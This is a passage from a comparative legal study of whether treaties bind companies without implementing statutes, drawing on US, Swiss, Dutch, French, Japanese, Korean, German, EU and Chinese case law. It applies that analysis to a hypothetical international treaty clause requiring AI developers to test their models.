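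A litigant who shows that a provision is self-executing may still lose. Hathaway and colleagues separate three ideas that courts often conflated: a self-executing treaty creates a domestic legal obligation, a private right belongs to an individual, and a private right of action lets that individual go to court for a remedy. In a footnote in *Medellín*, Roberts quoted an earlier Restatement's presumption that even treaties that benefit private persons generally do not let them sue. If a self-executing treaty required developers to warn the public about dangerous models, someone harmed by a model without a warning might still have no right under the treaty to sue the developer.

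#### Senate declarations

The Senate can often settle in advance whether a treaty is self-executing by attaching a declaration to its approval. When it approved the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, for example, it declared that Articles 1 to 27 were not self-executing. Bradley (2009), in *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality*, reports that courts have consistently treated such declarations as decisive. Presidents and senators said they used them on human rights treaties because they thought American law already met most of the obligations and worried that slightly different wording in a treaty would unsettle it. They also said they wanted any change in domestic rights to go through the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties.

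After *Medellín*, the Senate began to address self-execution more often, and for the first time it declared some treaties to be self-executing. Hathaway and colleagues count more than a dozen treaties with such declarations in 2008 alone. They suggest making this a general practice, with each declaration also specifying whether private parties can sue.

Some scholars doubt that the Senate can deny a treaty domestic effect, since the Supremacy Clause covers "all Treaties". Chung reports in *The Judicial Enforceability and Legal Effects of Treaty Reservations, Understandings, and Declarations* that some officials have also begun to worry that courts might not enforce the conditions on which the Senate approves treaties. The courts' record on self-execution so far gives little reason for that worry. If the Senate approved an AI treaty but declared it non-self-executing, a developer's lawyer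 could probably conclude from the declaration alone that American courts would not apply the treaty without an act of Congress.

### What lower courts have done since 2008

Hathaway and colleagues argue that within three years *Medellín* had changed how lower courts treat treaties. In *Mora v. New York* and *Gandara v. Bennett*, two federal appeals courts rejected damages claims by foreigners whom officials had not told of their consular rights. Both courts held that the consular convention gave the claimants no private rights, and the *Mora* court relied on the presumption in Roberts's footnote. In *Toor v. Holder*, a district court found a convention on the transfer of prisoners non-self-executing because it contained no express language making it self-executing.

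Their main example involves a company. McKesson, an American firm, sued Iran for taking its share of an Iranian dairy after the revolution of 1979. It relied on the Treaty of Amity between the two countries, which protects foreign-owned property and requires compensation for its seizure. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2001 that McKesson could sue under the treaty. In 2008, after *Medellín*, the same court held that it could not. The treaty was self-executing and promised compensation, but it did not specify how an owner was to obtain it, and the court refused to infer a right to sue. (McKesson won in the end, because the court later held that Iranian law gave it a claim.)

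Sloss (2012), in *Medellín's Influence on the Judicial Application of Treaties*, accepts part of this account but denies that the decision harmed treaties on private dealings. He distinguishes treaty provisions by the relationships they regulate. "Horizontal" provisions govern relations between states, "vertical" ones govern relations between a state and private parties, and "transnational" ones govern relations between private parties in different countries. American courts had hesitated to apply vertical provisions, such as the ban on seizing property in the McKesson case, since at least the 1960s.

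To test the claim about transnational provisions, Sloss searched for federal cases between January 2011 and February 2012 that cited any of six heavily litigated treaties, on matters such as arbitration, air travel and international sales. He found more than 300, and none invoked *Medellín*'s presumption against private lawsuits. This is good evidence that the decision did not disrupt commercial litigation, but it slightly overstates the point because Congress has passed implementing statutes for two of the six treaties, on arbitration and on child abduction. Judges in cases under those two had less reason to ask whether the treaty applied without a statute.

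A rule that lets a regulator inspect or fine an AI developer would be vertical in Sloss's sense. A rule that makes the developer pay a foreign customer for damage would be transnational, and American courts would be much more willing to apply it.

#### The insurance cases

The clearest recent rulings come from disputes over hurricane insurance. The New York Convention of 1958 requires countries to respect arbitration agreements. Under Article II(3), a court "shall" refer the parties to arbitration if they have agreed to it and one of them asks. Congress implemented the convention by amending the Federal Arbitration Act. But another statute, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, prevents an "Act of Congress" from overriding state insurance laws unless it specifically concerns insurance. Louisiana and Puerto Rico restrict arbitration clauses in insurance policies. Those restrictions may prevail if the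 convention operates only through its implementing statute, but if Article II(3) is law in its own right, it overrides them because a treaty is not an act of Congress.

In *Safety National v. Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for arbitration without deciding whether the convention was self-executing. It held that when Congress wrote "Act of Congress", it had not meant to include a treaty, even one implemented by statute. The Ninth Circuit later held that Article II(3) is self-executing, and the First Circuit agreed in 2023 in *Green Enterprises v. Hiscox*, a case from Puerto Rico.

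In 2025 the Second Circuit abandoned its 1995 position that the convention was not self-executing, which it had apparently adopted just because Congress had implemented the convention. Two companies had bought Louisiana properties damaged by Hurricane Ida, together with the former owners' insurance claims. They sued in Louisiana because they thought the insurers' offers were too low. The insurers, at Lloyd's of London, asked a federal court in New York to send the disputes to arbitration. Judge Lynch held that *Medellín* had superseded the 1995 approach. Article II(3) is self-executing because it is addressed to courts and uses "shall", so the two companies had to arbitrate.

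The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Finds Provision of New York Convention Self-Executing* points out that Judge Lynch used *Medellín* to find Article II(3) of the convention self-executing, though lawyers often regard that case as a defeat for self-executing treaties. President Johnson and a senator had said that the arbitration statute would need changes before the country joined the convention. Lynch reasoned that their statements did not show that Article II(3) in particular needed a statute. His approach would help anyone who relied on one precise article in an otherwise vague AI treaty.

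### Whether Medellín created a presumption

A presumption for or against self-execution matters when a treaty's text and history do not show whether it is self-executing. *Medellín* contains support for and against a presumption that treaties are not self-executing. Roberts wrote that a treaty is not domestic law unless Congress implements it or the treaty "conveys an intention" to be self-executing. Geslison (2009) reads the decision as creating a presumption that ratified treaties need legislation. But Roberts also denied that a treaty must use "talismanic words", and wrote that some agreements are self-executing and others are not. Stevens and the three dissenters rejected a presumption against self-execution. *Self-Execution of Treaties* (2008), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a contest between "internationalists", who want international law to have more force, and "nationalists",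 who see a threat to American sovereignty.

Vázquez (2008) argues in *Treaties as Law of the Land* that courts should presume treaties are self-executing. Because the Supremacy Clause lists treaties alongside statutes, he thinks courts should enforce a treaty whenever they would enforce a statute with the same content, unless there is a clear statement that the treaty needs legislation. He reads *Medellín* narrowly, as a case where complying with *Avena* required choices that judges could not make, so a treaty that requires no such choices would still be enforceable. He adds that his rule leaves the president and Senate in control, because they can attach a declaration when they want Congress to act first.

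Bradley replies that the Supremacy Clause does not by itself determine how far judges should enforce treaties. A treaty is also a bargain with another country, and political considerations such as reciprocity and reputation affect how a government performs it. He thinks courts should look for what the president and Senate intended. This view fits Roberts's opinion and explains why courts defer to Senate declarations. It works less well when the president and Senate never considered the question, which was common before 2008.

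John Yoo, a law professor whose articles Bradley summarises, went furthest in arguing against self-execution. He argued that the framers did not expect treaties to become domestic law on subjects within Congress's legislative powers, since that would let the president and Senate make law on those subjects without the House. Alternatively, he proposed that a treaty should be self-executing only if its makers clearly said so. His historical argument is hard to reconcile with *Ware v. Hylton* and the many later cases in which courts applied commercial treaties to subjects Congress could regulate. Bradley notes that Yoo essentially conceded that the case law had not followed the original understanding he described.

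In *A Textual Approach to Treaty Non-Self-Execution*, Ramsey (2015) argues that a treaty's text determines whether courts can apply it without an act of Congress. He holds that a non-self-executing treaty is still part of the supreme law, and that the unstated intentions of American officials cannot make a treaty unenforceable. In his view, a court declines to enforce a provision because the provision's text leaves the next step to someone else. This explains *Foster* and the result in *Medellín* well. The difficulty is that, as Breyer points out, negotiators seldom think about American courts when they choose their words, so a text may look mandatory or discretionary by accident.

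Sloss (2012), in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, thinks courts have been treating two questions as one. In his view, they should first interpret the treaty to find out what the United States has promised, and then use American constitutional and statutory law to find out which branch has the power to carry out the promise. He calls the treaty makers' supposed intention on the second question "fictitious", and Breyer's account of how treaties are negotiated supports him. However, Roberts expressly told courts to ask what the president and Senate had determined, so a lower court can hardly adopt Sloss's method in full.

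According to the Restatement (Fourth), the cases establish no general presumption for or against self-execution. This view gives judges no default rule when the evidence is evenly balanced, but it describes the decisions best. Courts have required express language in cases such as *Toor* but found treaties self-executing without it in the insurance cases.

The dispute hardly matters for the testing clause, since even Vázquez accepts that judges cannot enforce an obligation that requires political discretion. It could decide a case under a more precise clause:

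> A developer shall report a serious incident, as defined in Annex A, within 72 hours.

If the Senate approved a treaty clause requiring AI developers to file reports, and did so without comment, Vázquez's presumption would make the clause federal law. Ramsey might agree, since nothing in the text calls for further action. Yoo would require a statute, while Bradley would look for evidence of what the president and Senate intended. Even if courts accepted Vázquez's view, the clause would not specify which agency receives the reports or what happens to a developer that files none.

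### Treaties that govern companies directly

Some treaties impose enforceable liabilities on American companies without an implementing statute. The best known is the Montreal Convention of 1999, which covers airlines' liability on international flights and replaced the Warsaw Convention for most purposes. Under Articles 17 and 21, an airline must pay for a passenger's death or bodily injury if it was caused by an accident on board or while boarding or leaving the aircraft. The airline cannot avoid liability for the first 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies) of proven loss by proving that it was not at fault. That threshold, roughly $200,000, has applied since December 2024. Above it, the airline can avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The convention also specifies where the passenger can sue and sets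 a two-year time limit.

The Supreme Court had long treated the Warsaw Convention the same way. In *Olympic Airways v. Husain* (2004), it upheld damages for the family of a man with asthma who died on a flight after an attendant repeatedly refused to move him away from smokers. In *El Al v. Tseng* (1999), it held that a passenger who had suffered no bodily injury in a security search could not sue the airline under New York law, because the convention's rules were exclusive.

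The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods also applies directly. It governs many sales between businesses in different member countries, unless they agree to exclude it, and has been in force for the United States since 1988. The Reagan administration told the Senate that the convention needed no implementing statute. Delchi, an Italian maker of air conditioners, sued the American company Rotorex under the convention for shipping compressors below the agreed quality. A federal court awarded Delchi more than $1.2 million in damages, and in 1995 the Second Circuit upheld the award and allowed Delchi to claim some further losses. An American AI developer that buys servers from a German manufacturer may be subject to the convention without knowing it.

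American courts can apply these rules directly because the rules leave little for a legislature to add. They specify which private party owes the duty, who can claim, the conditions of liability and the remedy, which is usually money. Judges routinely decide such disputes under contract and injury law, and no new regulator or licence is needed. The president and Senate also knew that they were approving rules for private lawsuits.

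Older treaties of friendship, commerce and navigation give companies rights more often than duties. In *Asakura v. Seattle* (1924), a treaty with Japan let a Japanese pawnbroker stay in business despite a city ordinance that limited licences to citizens. *Reviving the Treaty of Friendship* (2017) suggests that these treaties may sometimes give foreign investors stronger protection in American courts than citizens have under the Constitution. A foreign AI company might use such a treaty to challenge a state law that discriminated against it.

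A convention can contain both directly applicable rules and instructions to governments. Article 50 of the Montreal Convention, for example, requires states to make their airlines carry adequate insurance. It does not specify an amount, and a passenger could hardly ask a court to set one.

| Provision | Who has to act | Would an American court apply it without a statute? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 94(1), on complying with judgments | Political branches | No |
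| New York Convention, Article II(3), on arbitration | Courts | Yes, in the First, Second and Ninth Circuits |
| Montreal Convention, Articles 17 and 21, on injured passengers | Airlines | Yes |
| Montreal Convention, Article 50, on insurance | Governments | Almost certainly not |
| The invented clause on testing AI models | Governments | Almost certainly not |

An AI treaty written like the Montreal Convention could bind American developers without an act of Congress once the Senate approved it and it entered into force, unless the Senate declared it non-self-executing. The treaty might make developers pay for specified kinds of damage if they had released a model without running listed tests. It would work mainly through claims brought after someone had suffered harm, so governments that want inspections and approval before release need a different kind of law.

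### What only Congress can do

Lawyers generally agree that some things require a statute, however clearly a treaty is written. Bradley's examples are appropriating money and creating criminal liability. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, which involves both houses of Congress. Federal crimes must also come from statutes. In *The Over the Top* (1925), a British schooner had sold whisky to an undercover agent off the New England coast during Prohibition. A treaty with Britain let American officers board and seize British ships within an hour's sailing of the shore. The judge held that the treaty did not make the sale a crime there, because Congress had not extended its liquor laws that far.

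A treaty alone could not authorize imprisoning an AI executive or funding an inspectorate. Whether it could authorize civil fines is less settled in theory, but federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, so an agency would need a statute before it could inspect a developer, demand documents or impose a penalty.

Congress has wide power to pass statutes that carry out treaties. In 1913 it passed an act protecting migratory birds, but two federal courts held that the subject belonged to the states. The United States made a treaty to protect the birds with Britain, acting for Canada, in 1916, and Congress passed a new act in 1918 to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing the act. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld the act by seven votes to two. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was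 valid, Congress could pass the laws necessary and proper to carry it out, even if it could not have passed them without the treaty. Lord Atkin reached the opposite result for Canada in the Labour Conventions case.

The limits of this power came up in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, had learned that a friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she received a six-year sentence. Bond argued that the treaty could not give Congress power over a local assault.

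All nine justices ruled for Bond, but six of them avoided the constitutional question. Roberts wrote that the Chemical Weapons Convention was not self-executing, so the case depended on the statute. He held that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant the statute to cover an ordinary local crime. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have held the statute unconstitutional as applied to Bond. He thought *Holland* was wrong because a power to make treaties does not include a power to legislate on any subject the treaties cover. *Holland* remains the law, though a future Court might narrow it.

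Congress would rarely need *Holland* to regulate AI developers. Large companies sell access to their models across state lines, and Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce covers those sales. The treaty might matter in marginal cases, such as a university group that trains a model for its own use and sells nothing. Even then, Congress could argue that such projects affect the national market. After *Bond*, Congress would be wise to state clearly which small or local projects the statute covers.

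Congress can also override a treaty. A self-executing treaty has the same rank as a federal statute, above state law and below the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*. Courts first try to read the two consistently, and they do not lightly conclude that Congress meant to break a treaty, but if the two conflict, the later one prevails. If a self-executing treaty made developers liable for damage that their models cause, and Congress later passed a statute clearly exempting developers who publish their models' weights, American judges would have to apply the exemption, even though it put the United States in breach of the treaty.

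## Why monist constitutions still need implementing statutes

Several constitutions give treaties more weight than the American one does. In France and the Netherlands a treaty can prevail even over a later statute, and in Switzerland it becomes national law on the day it starts to bind the state. Even in these countries, most treaties about business conduct impose no duties on companies until parliament passes a statute, much as in Britain.

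A rule can be valid law without imposing a duty on companies. The Swiss constitution, for example, requires the federation to legislate on the protection of animals. An inspector could not fine a farmer under that article, because it binds the legislature and contains no rule on how to keep cattle. Many treaty clauses work the same way in a monist system.

### What stands between a valid treaty and a company

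Most treaty clauses on business conduct, like the invented testing clause, address the state, not companies. French judges have warned against reading too much into such wording, since most treaties use it. In 2012 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that a provision can have direct effect even if it says that states must act. Two associations had used a convention on migrant workers to challenge a government decree that kept some foreigners from claiming a right to housing, and they won. But they were claiming rights against the state, and a clause can create such rights without imposing any duty on companies.

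A clause may also be too vague to decide a case. Article 5(3) of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires states to protect their health policies from the interests of the tobacco industry. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking relied on it to challenge the government's close ties with the industry. According to the University of Groningen's *Court decision concerning close ties between Dutch government and tobacco industry*, a court in The Hague held in November 2015 that the clause has no direct effect. To apply it, the judges would have had to decide for themselves which contacts with the industry were too close.

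The legality principle creates a different problem for penalties. The Dutch constitution allows criminal penalties only under an act of parliament, and the French constitution leaves serious offences and their punishment to statute. The EU's Court of Justice applied the principle in *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987), a case about a Dutch café company that sold carbonated tap water as mineral water. An EU directive, which is a law that requires member states to legislate, reserved that name for natural waters, but the Netherlands had missed the deadline to implement it. The court held that a directive cannot create or increase criminal liability without a national law. Treaty clauses on business conduct resemble directives in this respect because both require states to make rules for others.

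Even when a statute exists, courts may look closely at whether it authorises a particular rule. After the Dutch government banned smoking in cafés by decree in 2008, some owners without staff argued that the Tobacco Act did not authorise applying the ban to them. A memorandum to the Tweede Kamer (2013), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, lists four lower-court rulings on these prosecutions before the Supreme Court settled the point in the government's favour in 2010.

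Someone also has to inspect the companies, which takes staff, money and legal powers. The Eerste Kamer's *Memorie van antwoord* (2014), a set of government answers to the Dutch upper house, reports that the food and consumer safety authority gained seventeen posts in January 2014, partly to raise its inspections for smoking in cafés and similar places by 2,000 to 6,000 a year. A treaty cannot create posts like these, because the national legislature controls the budget and an agency has only the powers that national law gives it.

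Better drafting can remove some of these obstacles. Negotiators could place duties directly on developers and define the tests, as the Montreal Convention does for airlines and their liability. But they could not hire inspectors for the Dutch government, and a criminal court would probably require a statute before punishing anyone.

### Switzerland

Swiss lawyers have set out the distinction between validity and direct applicability unusually clearly. According to the Bundesamt für Justiz's *Ausführungsrecht zu internationalen Übereinkommen* (1994), an opinion from the Federal Office of Justice, Switzerland follows the monist theory. International rules become part of Swiss law as soon as they bind the country, and every state body must respect them. Whether a rule is "self-executing", the term Swiss lawyers use for a directly applicable rule, is a separate question. The opinion gives the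 Federal Supreme Court's settled criteria:

1. A court can decide a case on the rule, because its content is clear and definite enough.
2. The rule concerns the rights and duties of individuals.
3. It addresses the authorities that apply the law, and not just those that make it.

The Bundesamt für Justiz's later study of AI regulation, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), describes how the court uses these criteria. Judges read the provision in its context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and ask whether it is unconditional and clear enough to decide a particular case. They are more willing to apply it if individuals badly need the protection, and less willing if the subject is complex, individual cases would be hard to assess, or the result would greatly affect the state as a whole or public finances. They are also reluctant to apply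 it if they would have to make a political judgment or settle a question of principle.

The testing clause would do poorly on almost all of these points. To decide whether a developer had tested a model properly, a judge would need technical evidence on a subject where experts disagree, and would have to decide how much risk the public should accept. Someone living near a chemical plant might argue that people badly need protection from models that help make weapons, but that argument alone would hardly outweigh the other points. The office found that even the Council of Europe's AI convention was not directly applicable.

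A person can still complain to a Swiss court that the legislature has failed to carry out a treaty. If the treaty requires action without specifying how, the Bundesamt für Justiz expects the court only to call on the legislature to act. The Federal Supreme Court did this in 2011, after the canton of Zug had let its gender equality commission lapse. It held that the canton needed some institution or measure to carry out the UN convention on discrimination against women, but left the choice to the canton. A similar ruling on the testing clause would put pressure on parliament but impose no new duties on developers.

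#### Can the treaty take the place of a statute?

The 1994 opinion dealt with two Council of Europe conventions on animal protection. The office examined whether the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, could issue ordinances based directly on them. This would have been quicker than legislation, since an ordinance needs no vote in parliament. The office concluded that the Federal Council could not do so. If a treaty is not self-executing, important rules need a formal statute, and the treaty cannot take the place of that statute.

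The office considered two arguments for the quicker route. One was that parliament had already decided the matter by approving the treaty. The office replied that approval binds Switzerland towards other countries and makes the treaty a separate source of law, but does not create a Swiss statute. Even if the argument were sound, it would apply only to treaties on which citizens could have demanded a referendum.

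The other argument was that treaties and statutes have the same rank, so the government could issue ordinances under either. Its supporters relied on an article of the old constitution that required the Federal Supreme Court to apply both, even if they were unconstitutional. The office answered that the article dealt only with how treaties and statutes relate to the constitution, not with how they relate to each other.

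The office insisted on a statute mainly to protect direct democracy. Swiss citizens could generally demand a referendum on federal statutes, but only on a few kinds of treaty, such as one that took the country into an international organisation. Neither animal convention had been open to a referendum, so if the government had used them in place of a statute, citizens would have lost a vote they normally had. The office added that such treaties often leave a state wide freedom to choose its methods. It thought parliament and the voters should have a say in that choice, even if the treaty itself could have gone to a referendum.

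The office accepted that the government may issue ordinances for self-executing treaties, but only to fill in the details of what those treaties already require. For example, if a treaty imposed a precise reporting duty on developers, an ordinance could prescribe the form to use but could not create a new duty to report.

This was an opinion by government lawyers, not a court ruling, and the office admitted that scholars had barely discussed the question. One of the few who had, Markus Boehringer, argued in a 1970 book that the government may carry out treaties by ordinance, but official practice since the 1950s supported the office. Switzerland has since replaced the constitution on which the opinion relied, and citizens can now demand a referendum on any treaty that needs a federal statute to carry it out, which weakens the argument about lost votes. But Article 164 of the new constitution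 requires a federal statute for the basic rules on people's rights and duties, so the office's conclusion is better supported than before.

### France, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Constitutions differ in how they let treaties in and in how they rank them.

| Country | Main rule | Rank against ordinary statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Article 5: the federation and the cantons must respect international law | Usually above |
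| Netherlands | Articles 93 and 94: provisions that can bind everyone do so once published, and override conflicting statutes | Above |
| France | Article 55: ratified treaties prevail once published, if the other party applies them | Above |
| Japan | Article 98: the country must faithfully observe its treaties | Above, on the prevailing view |
| South Korea | Article 6: treaties have the same effect as domestic law | Equal |
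| Germany | Article 59: treaties on subjects of federal legislation need a federal statute of assent | Equal |

The Dutch constitution is unusual because it itself provides for some treaty provisions to apply directly. Articles 93 and 94 cover a treaty provision only if its content can bind everyone, so a vague instruction to governments does not override national law. Dutch judges may set aside a statute that breaches a qualifying provision, even though they may not review whether the statute complies with the constitution.

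In France, the coffee company Cafés Jacques Vabre brought the case that established the force of Article 55. It had imported instant coffee from the Netherlands and paid a tax that it thought discriminated against imports. In 1975 the Court of Cassation held that the treaty setting up the European Economic Community prevailed over a later French statute, and the company got its money back. The judges did not need to find a penalty or a regulator in the treaty because it relieved the company of a burden.

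A treaty that would impose burdens usually goes through the French parliament anyway, because Article 53 requires a statute before the government can ratify a treaty that changes matters reserved for legislation. But that statute typically consists of a single article authorising ratification, with no test methods or fines for developers.

Japan's courts also require a treaty to be precise before they apply it. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union held Japanese prisoners in Siberia and made them work. Some of them later sued Japan for their unpaid wages, relying partly on a Geneva Convention. The Tokyo High Court rejected the claim in 1993. It thought a provision had to be especially clear if it required the state to spend money.

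Japanese governments usually avoid the problem by changing the law before joining a treaty. Japan signed the UN convention against organised crime in 2000, and the Diet, its parliament, approved it in 2003. But the convention required states to criminalise certain conduct, such as agreeing to commit a serious offence, and the government thought it needed new legislation before joining. The Diet passed a disputed conspiracy law in 2017, and Japan joined weeks later.

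A treaty can still affect a Japanese company through an existing statute. A bathhouse in Otaru turned away customers who looked foreign, including one who had become a Japanese citizen. In 2002 the Sapporo District Court held that human rights treaties do not directly govern relations between private parties, but it used them to interpret the general rules of the Civil Code. It ordered the company to pay the three claimants one million yen each. A person harmed by an untested AI model might similarly argue that a careful developer would have met the treaty's standard. The claim would still depend on the Civil Code, and it could be brought only after the harm had occurred.

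South Korea provides the best judicial support for a penalty based on a treaty. In a 1998 case about customs evasion, a defendant complained that the agreement establishing the World Trade Organization (WTO) had led to a heavier sentence. The Constitutional Court replied that a properly concluded and published treaty has the force of domestic law, so it can create an offence or increase a punishment. Read literally, this would remove the objection based on the legality principle. But a Korean statute already made customs evasion a crime and set the penalties, while the WTO agreement affected only the tariffs. The ruling is therefore weak support for fining a developer under a treaty that does not provide for fines.

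Article 6 of Korea's constitution gives a treaty the same effect as a statute, but judges still ask whom each provision concerns. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that a Chinese tile maker could not use WTO rules to challenge an anti-dumping duty, because those rules govern relations between governments and a private party cannot sue on them directly.

### Germany's two statutes

In Germany, a treaty on a subject of federal legislation needs a statute of assent from parliament under Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, the country's constitution. This statute authorises ratification and gives the treaty the force of federal law, but it does not make the treaty's words any more precise. German courts still examine a provision's wording, purpose and content to decide whether they can apply it like a domestic rule.

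Germany therefore often passes a second statute. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, it adopted the statute of assent in July 1994 and a separate implementing act in August. The implementing act contained the reporting duties, inspection powers and criminal penalties that affected chemical firms. Britain needed only one act, because its ministers can ratify a treaty without a statute.

Assent would also do little to satisfy the legality principle. Article 103(2) of the Basic Law allows punishment only if a law defined the offence before the act was committed. A statute that merely assented to the testing clause would leave a developer unsure which tests the law required.

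The German parliament can also pass a statute that departs from an earlier treaty, as the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2015 in a case about a tax agreement with Turkey. A German developer that faced a directly applicable treaty duty could therefore lobby for a statute to remove it. Such a statute would be less reliable in France or the Netherlands, where a court could set it aside.

### The Dutch smoking ban

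Article 8(2) of the tobacco convention, a broad clause on smoke in indoor public places, did change what businesses in the Netherlands had to do. The Dutch government, like Beenakker, thought the clause needed national measures to take effect.

The Netherlands banned smoking in cafés, restaurants and hotels in July 2008. Three years later the government exempted cafés smaller than 70 square metres with no staff. The non-smokers' association CAN sued the state, arguing that the exemption broke the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, and the appeal court in The Hague agreed in early 2013. About 2,000 small businesses stood to lose from the end of the exemption.

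*Vragen van de leden Rutte en Taverne* (Rutte, Taverne and Van Rijn, 2013), an exchange between two members of parliament and the junior health minister, records the government's response. The minister said the clause did not bind everyone within the meaning of Articles 93 and 94. It obliged states to take effective measures but did not prescribe which ones. When parliament approved the convention in 2004, the government had thought no statute needed changing. The state appealed, arguing that it could protect people from smoke in ways other than a ban.

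The Dutch Supreme Court ruled against the state on 10 October 2014. The Eerste Kamer document explains that the court looked at the result the treaty required. If that result is unconditional and precise enough, a provision can have direct effect even if the legislature can choose how to achieve it. The court found that Article 8(2) required effective protection in public buildings and that these included small cafés, so the exemption had no legal force.

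Van Rijn (2014) told the upper house in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* that the smoking ban had covered all cafés since the day of the judgment and that inspectors would enforce it. He still asked the house to pass a pending bill so that the text of the law would match the judgment. Parliament soon passed it as the *Wet van 5 november 2014, houdende verduidelijking van de rookverboden* (Staatsblad, 2014).

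This case is an exception to the usual pattern, because a campaign group used a treaty against the state and thousands of businesses lost the freedom to allow smoking. But the ban itself came from Dutch law, not the treaty. According to the extracts in Tobacco Control Laws' *Dutch Association of CAN v. Netherlands*, the judges noted that the original 2008 rules had already required small café owners to forbid smoking. They therefore rejected the argument that the exemption was a temporary measure while the state prepared its rules. Once the exemption ended, the older ban applied again, along with its fines and inspectors.

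If the Netherlands had never banned smoking in cafés, CAN would have had no exemption to challenge. It could have asked a court to declare the state in breach, but the court could not have ordered parliament to pass a statute, because the Supreme Court had ruled out such orders in a 2003 case about nitrate pollution.

The same kind of case could affect AI developers. Suppose the Netherlands ratified the testing clause and passed a statute requiring tests but exempting small developers. A campaign group could ask a court to remove the exemption. The state would argue that the clause lets it choose "appropriate measures", but under the 2014 reasoning this argument might fail. The group would still have to show that "dangerous capabilities" was precise enough for a court to apply, which is harder than showing that a café is a public place. If the group won, small developers would have to run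 the tests that the statute already required of larger ones.

#### Smoking rooms and the treaty's guidelines

CAN then challenged the rule that let cafés and restaurants keep closed smoking rooms. The district court in The Hague ruled against CAN in September 2016, finding that Article 8(2) did not require a total ban and had no direct effect on this point. The court refused to consider guidelines that the convention's member states had adopted in 2007, because these were not part of the convention. Karapetian (2016), in *The Hague Court Ruling of 14-09-2016*, criticised that refusal, regarding the guidelines as a later agreement on what the convention means because the members had adopted them unanimously. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, courts must take such agreements into account.

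The appeal court took a similar view in February 2018. Tobacco Control Laws' *Dutch Non-Smokers Association CAN v. Netherlands* quotes the court's reasoning that the guidelines are not binding by themselves but still matter for interpreting Article 8(2). The court concluded from them that separate smoking rooms do not protect people adequately. The Supreme Court upheld the result in September 2019.

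This part of the litigation may matter more to AI developers than the first, because governments could agree on a broad AI treaty and let a conference of its members adopt testing guidelines later. Those guidelines might make a vague treaty clause precise enough for a Dutch court to apply, without a new treaty or a vote in the Dutch parliament.

Enforcement again depended on the government. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2019), a letter from a later junior health minister, explains that the 2019 ruling banned the rooms immediately, although a deal had given the hospitality industry until 2022 to close them. The minister gave businesses until 1 April 2020, so for more than six months inspectors would only warn cafés that broke the law by keeping a smoking room. After that date, a first violation would cost €600, and the fine would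 double with each further one up to €4,500.

### Treaties that the European Union joins

The European Union can also conclude treaties, which bind its institutions and member states under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The Court of Justice held in 1974 that such an agreement becomes an integral part of EU law once in force. It ranks above EU regulations and directives but below the EU's founding treaties. A court in Ireland, a dualist country, may therefore have to apply an EU agreement that the Irish parliament has never enacted.

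Anyone relying on a treaty provision must still show that it applies directly. The leading test comes from *Demirel* (1987). Meryem Demirel, a Turkish woman, had joined her husband in Germany on a visitor's visa, and the city of Schwäbisch Gmünd ordered her to leave. She relied on the association agreement between Turkey and the European Economic Community, which provided for the gradual introduction of free movement for workers. The court held that a provision applies directly if, given its wording and the agreement's purpose and nature, it contains a clear and precise obligation that does not depend on any further measure. The provisions she cited set out a programme for later decisions, so they did not apply directly.

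In *Intertanko* (2008), several shipping industry bodies, including an association of tanker owners, challenged an EU directive that required penalties for pollution from ships. They argued that it was stricter than allowed by the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The court would not test the directive against MARPOL because the EU itself had not joined it, although all the member states had. The EU does belong to the Convention on the Law of the Sea, but the court held that this convention mainly governs relations between states and does not give ship owners rights of their own, so they could not use it to challenge the directive either.

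Article 216(2) therefore applies only if the EU itself joins. If all 27 member states ratified an AI treaty and the EU stayed out, EU law would normally leave the treaty's effect to each national constitution. If the EU did join, a developer might be unable to use the treaty to challenge EU rules that went beyond it.

The court has been more willing to apply precise environmental rules. A group of fishermen sued the electricity company EDF for releasing fresh water from a power station into the Étang de Berre, a saltwater lagoon in southern France. A protocol on pollution in the Mediterranean, which the EU had joined, required authorisation from the national authorities for such discharges. The Court of Justice held in 2004 that the fishermen could rely on the protocol in a French court.

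The case comes close to what van Eijken, Verhoeven and colleagues call direct horizontal effect, where a rule of EU law directly imposes obligations on private parties. However, EDF was still a public body at the time, and France already had authorities that issued permits. A treaty clause that banned releasing an AI model without a licence might be just as clear, but if no national authority could issue the licence, a court would have to choose between blocking every release and waiting for legislation.

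### China

China's constitution specifies who negotiates and ratifies treaties, but not what force they have in its courts. The Foreign Relations Law, in force since 1 July 2023, only partly fills the gap. Article 30 commits the state to performing its treaties in good faith. Article 31 requires the state to take appropriate measures to implement and apply them, and says that applying a treaty must not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests. Neither article makes treaties in general directly applicable.

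Chinese courts had long applied treaties in disputes with a foreign element. A 1986 civil statute gave treaties priority over conflicting Chinese law in such cases, but the Civil Code that replaced it in 2021 had no equivalent rule. An interpretation by the Supreme People's Court (2023), which took effect on 1 January 2024, restored this priority except where China has made a reservation. Several statutes, including those on shipping and civil aviation, still have their own treaty clauses, and the interpretation extends the same approach to other foreign-related civil and commercial cases.

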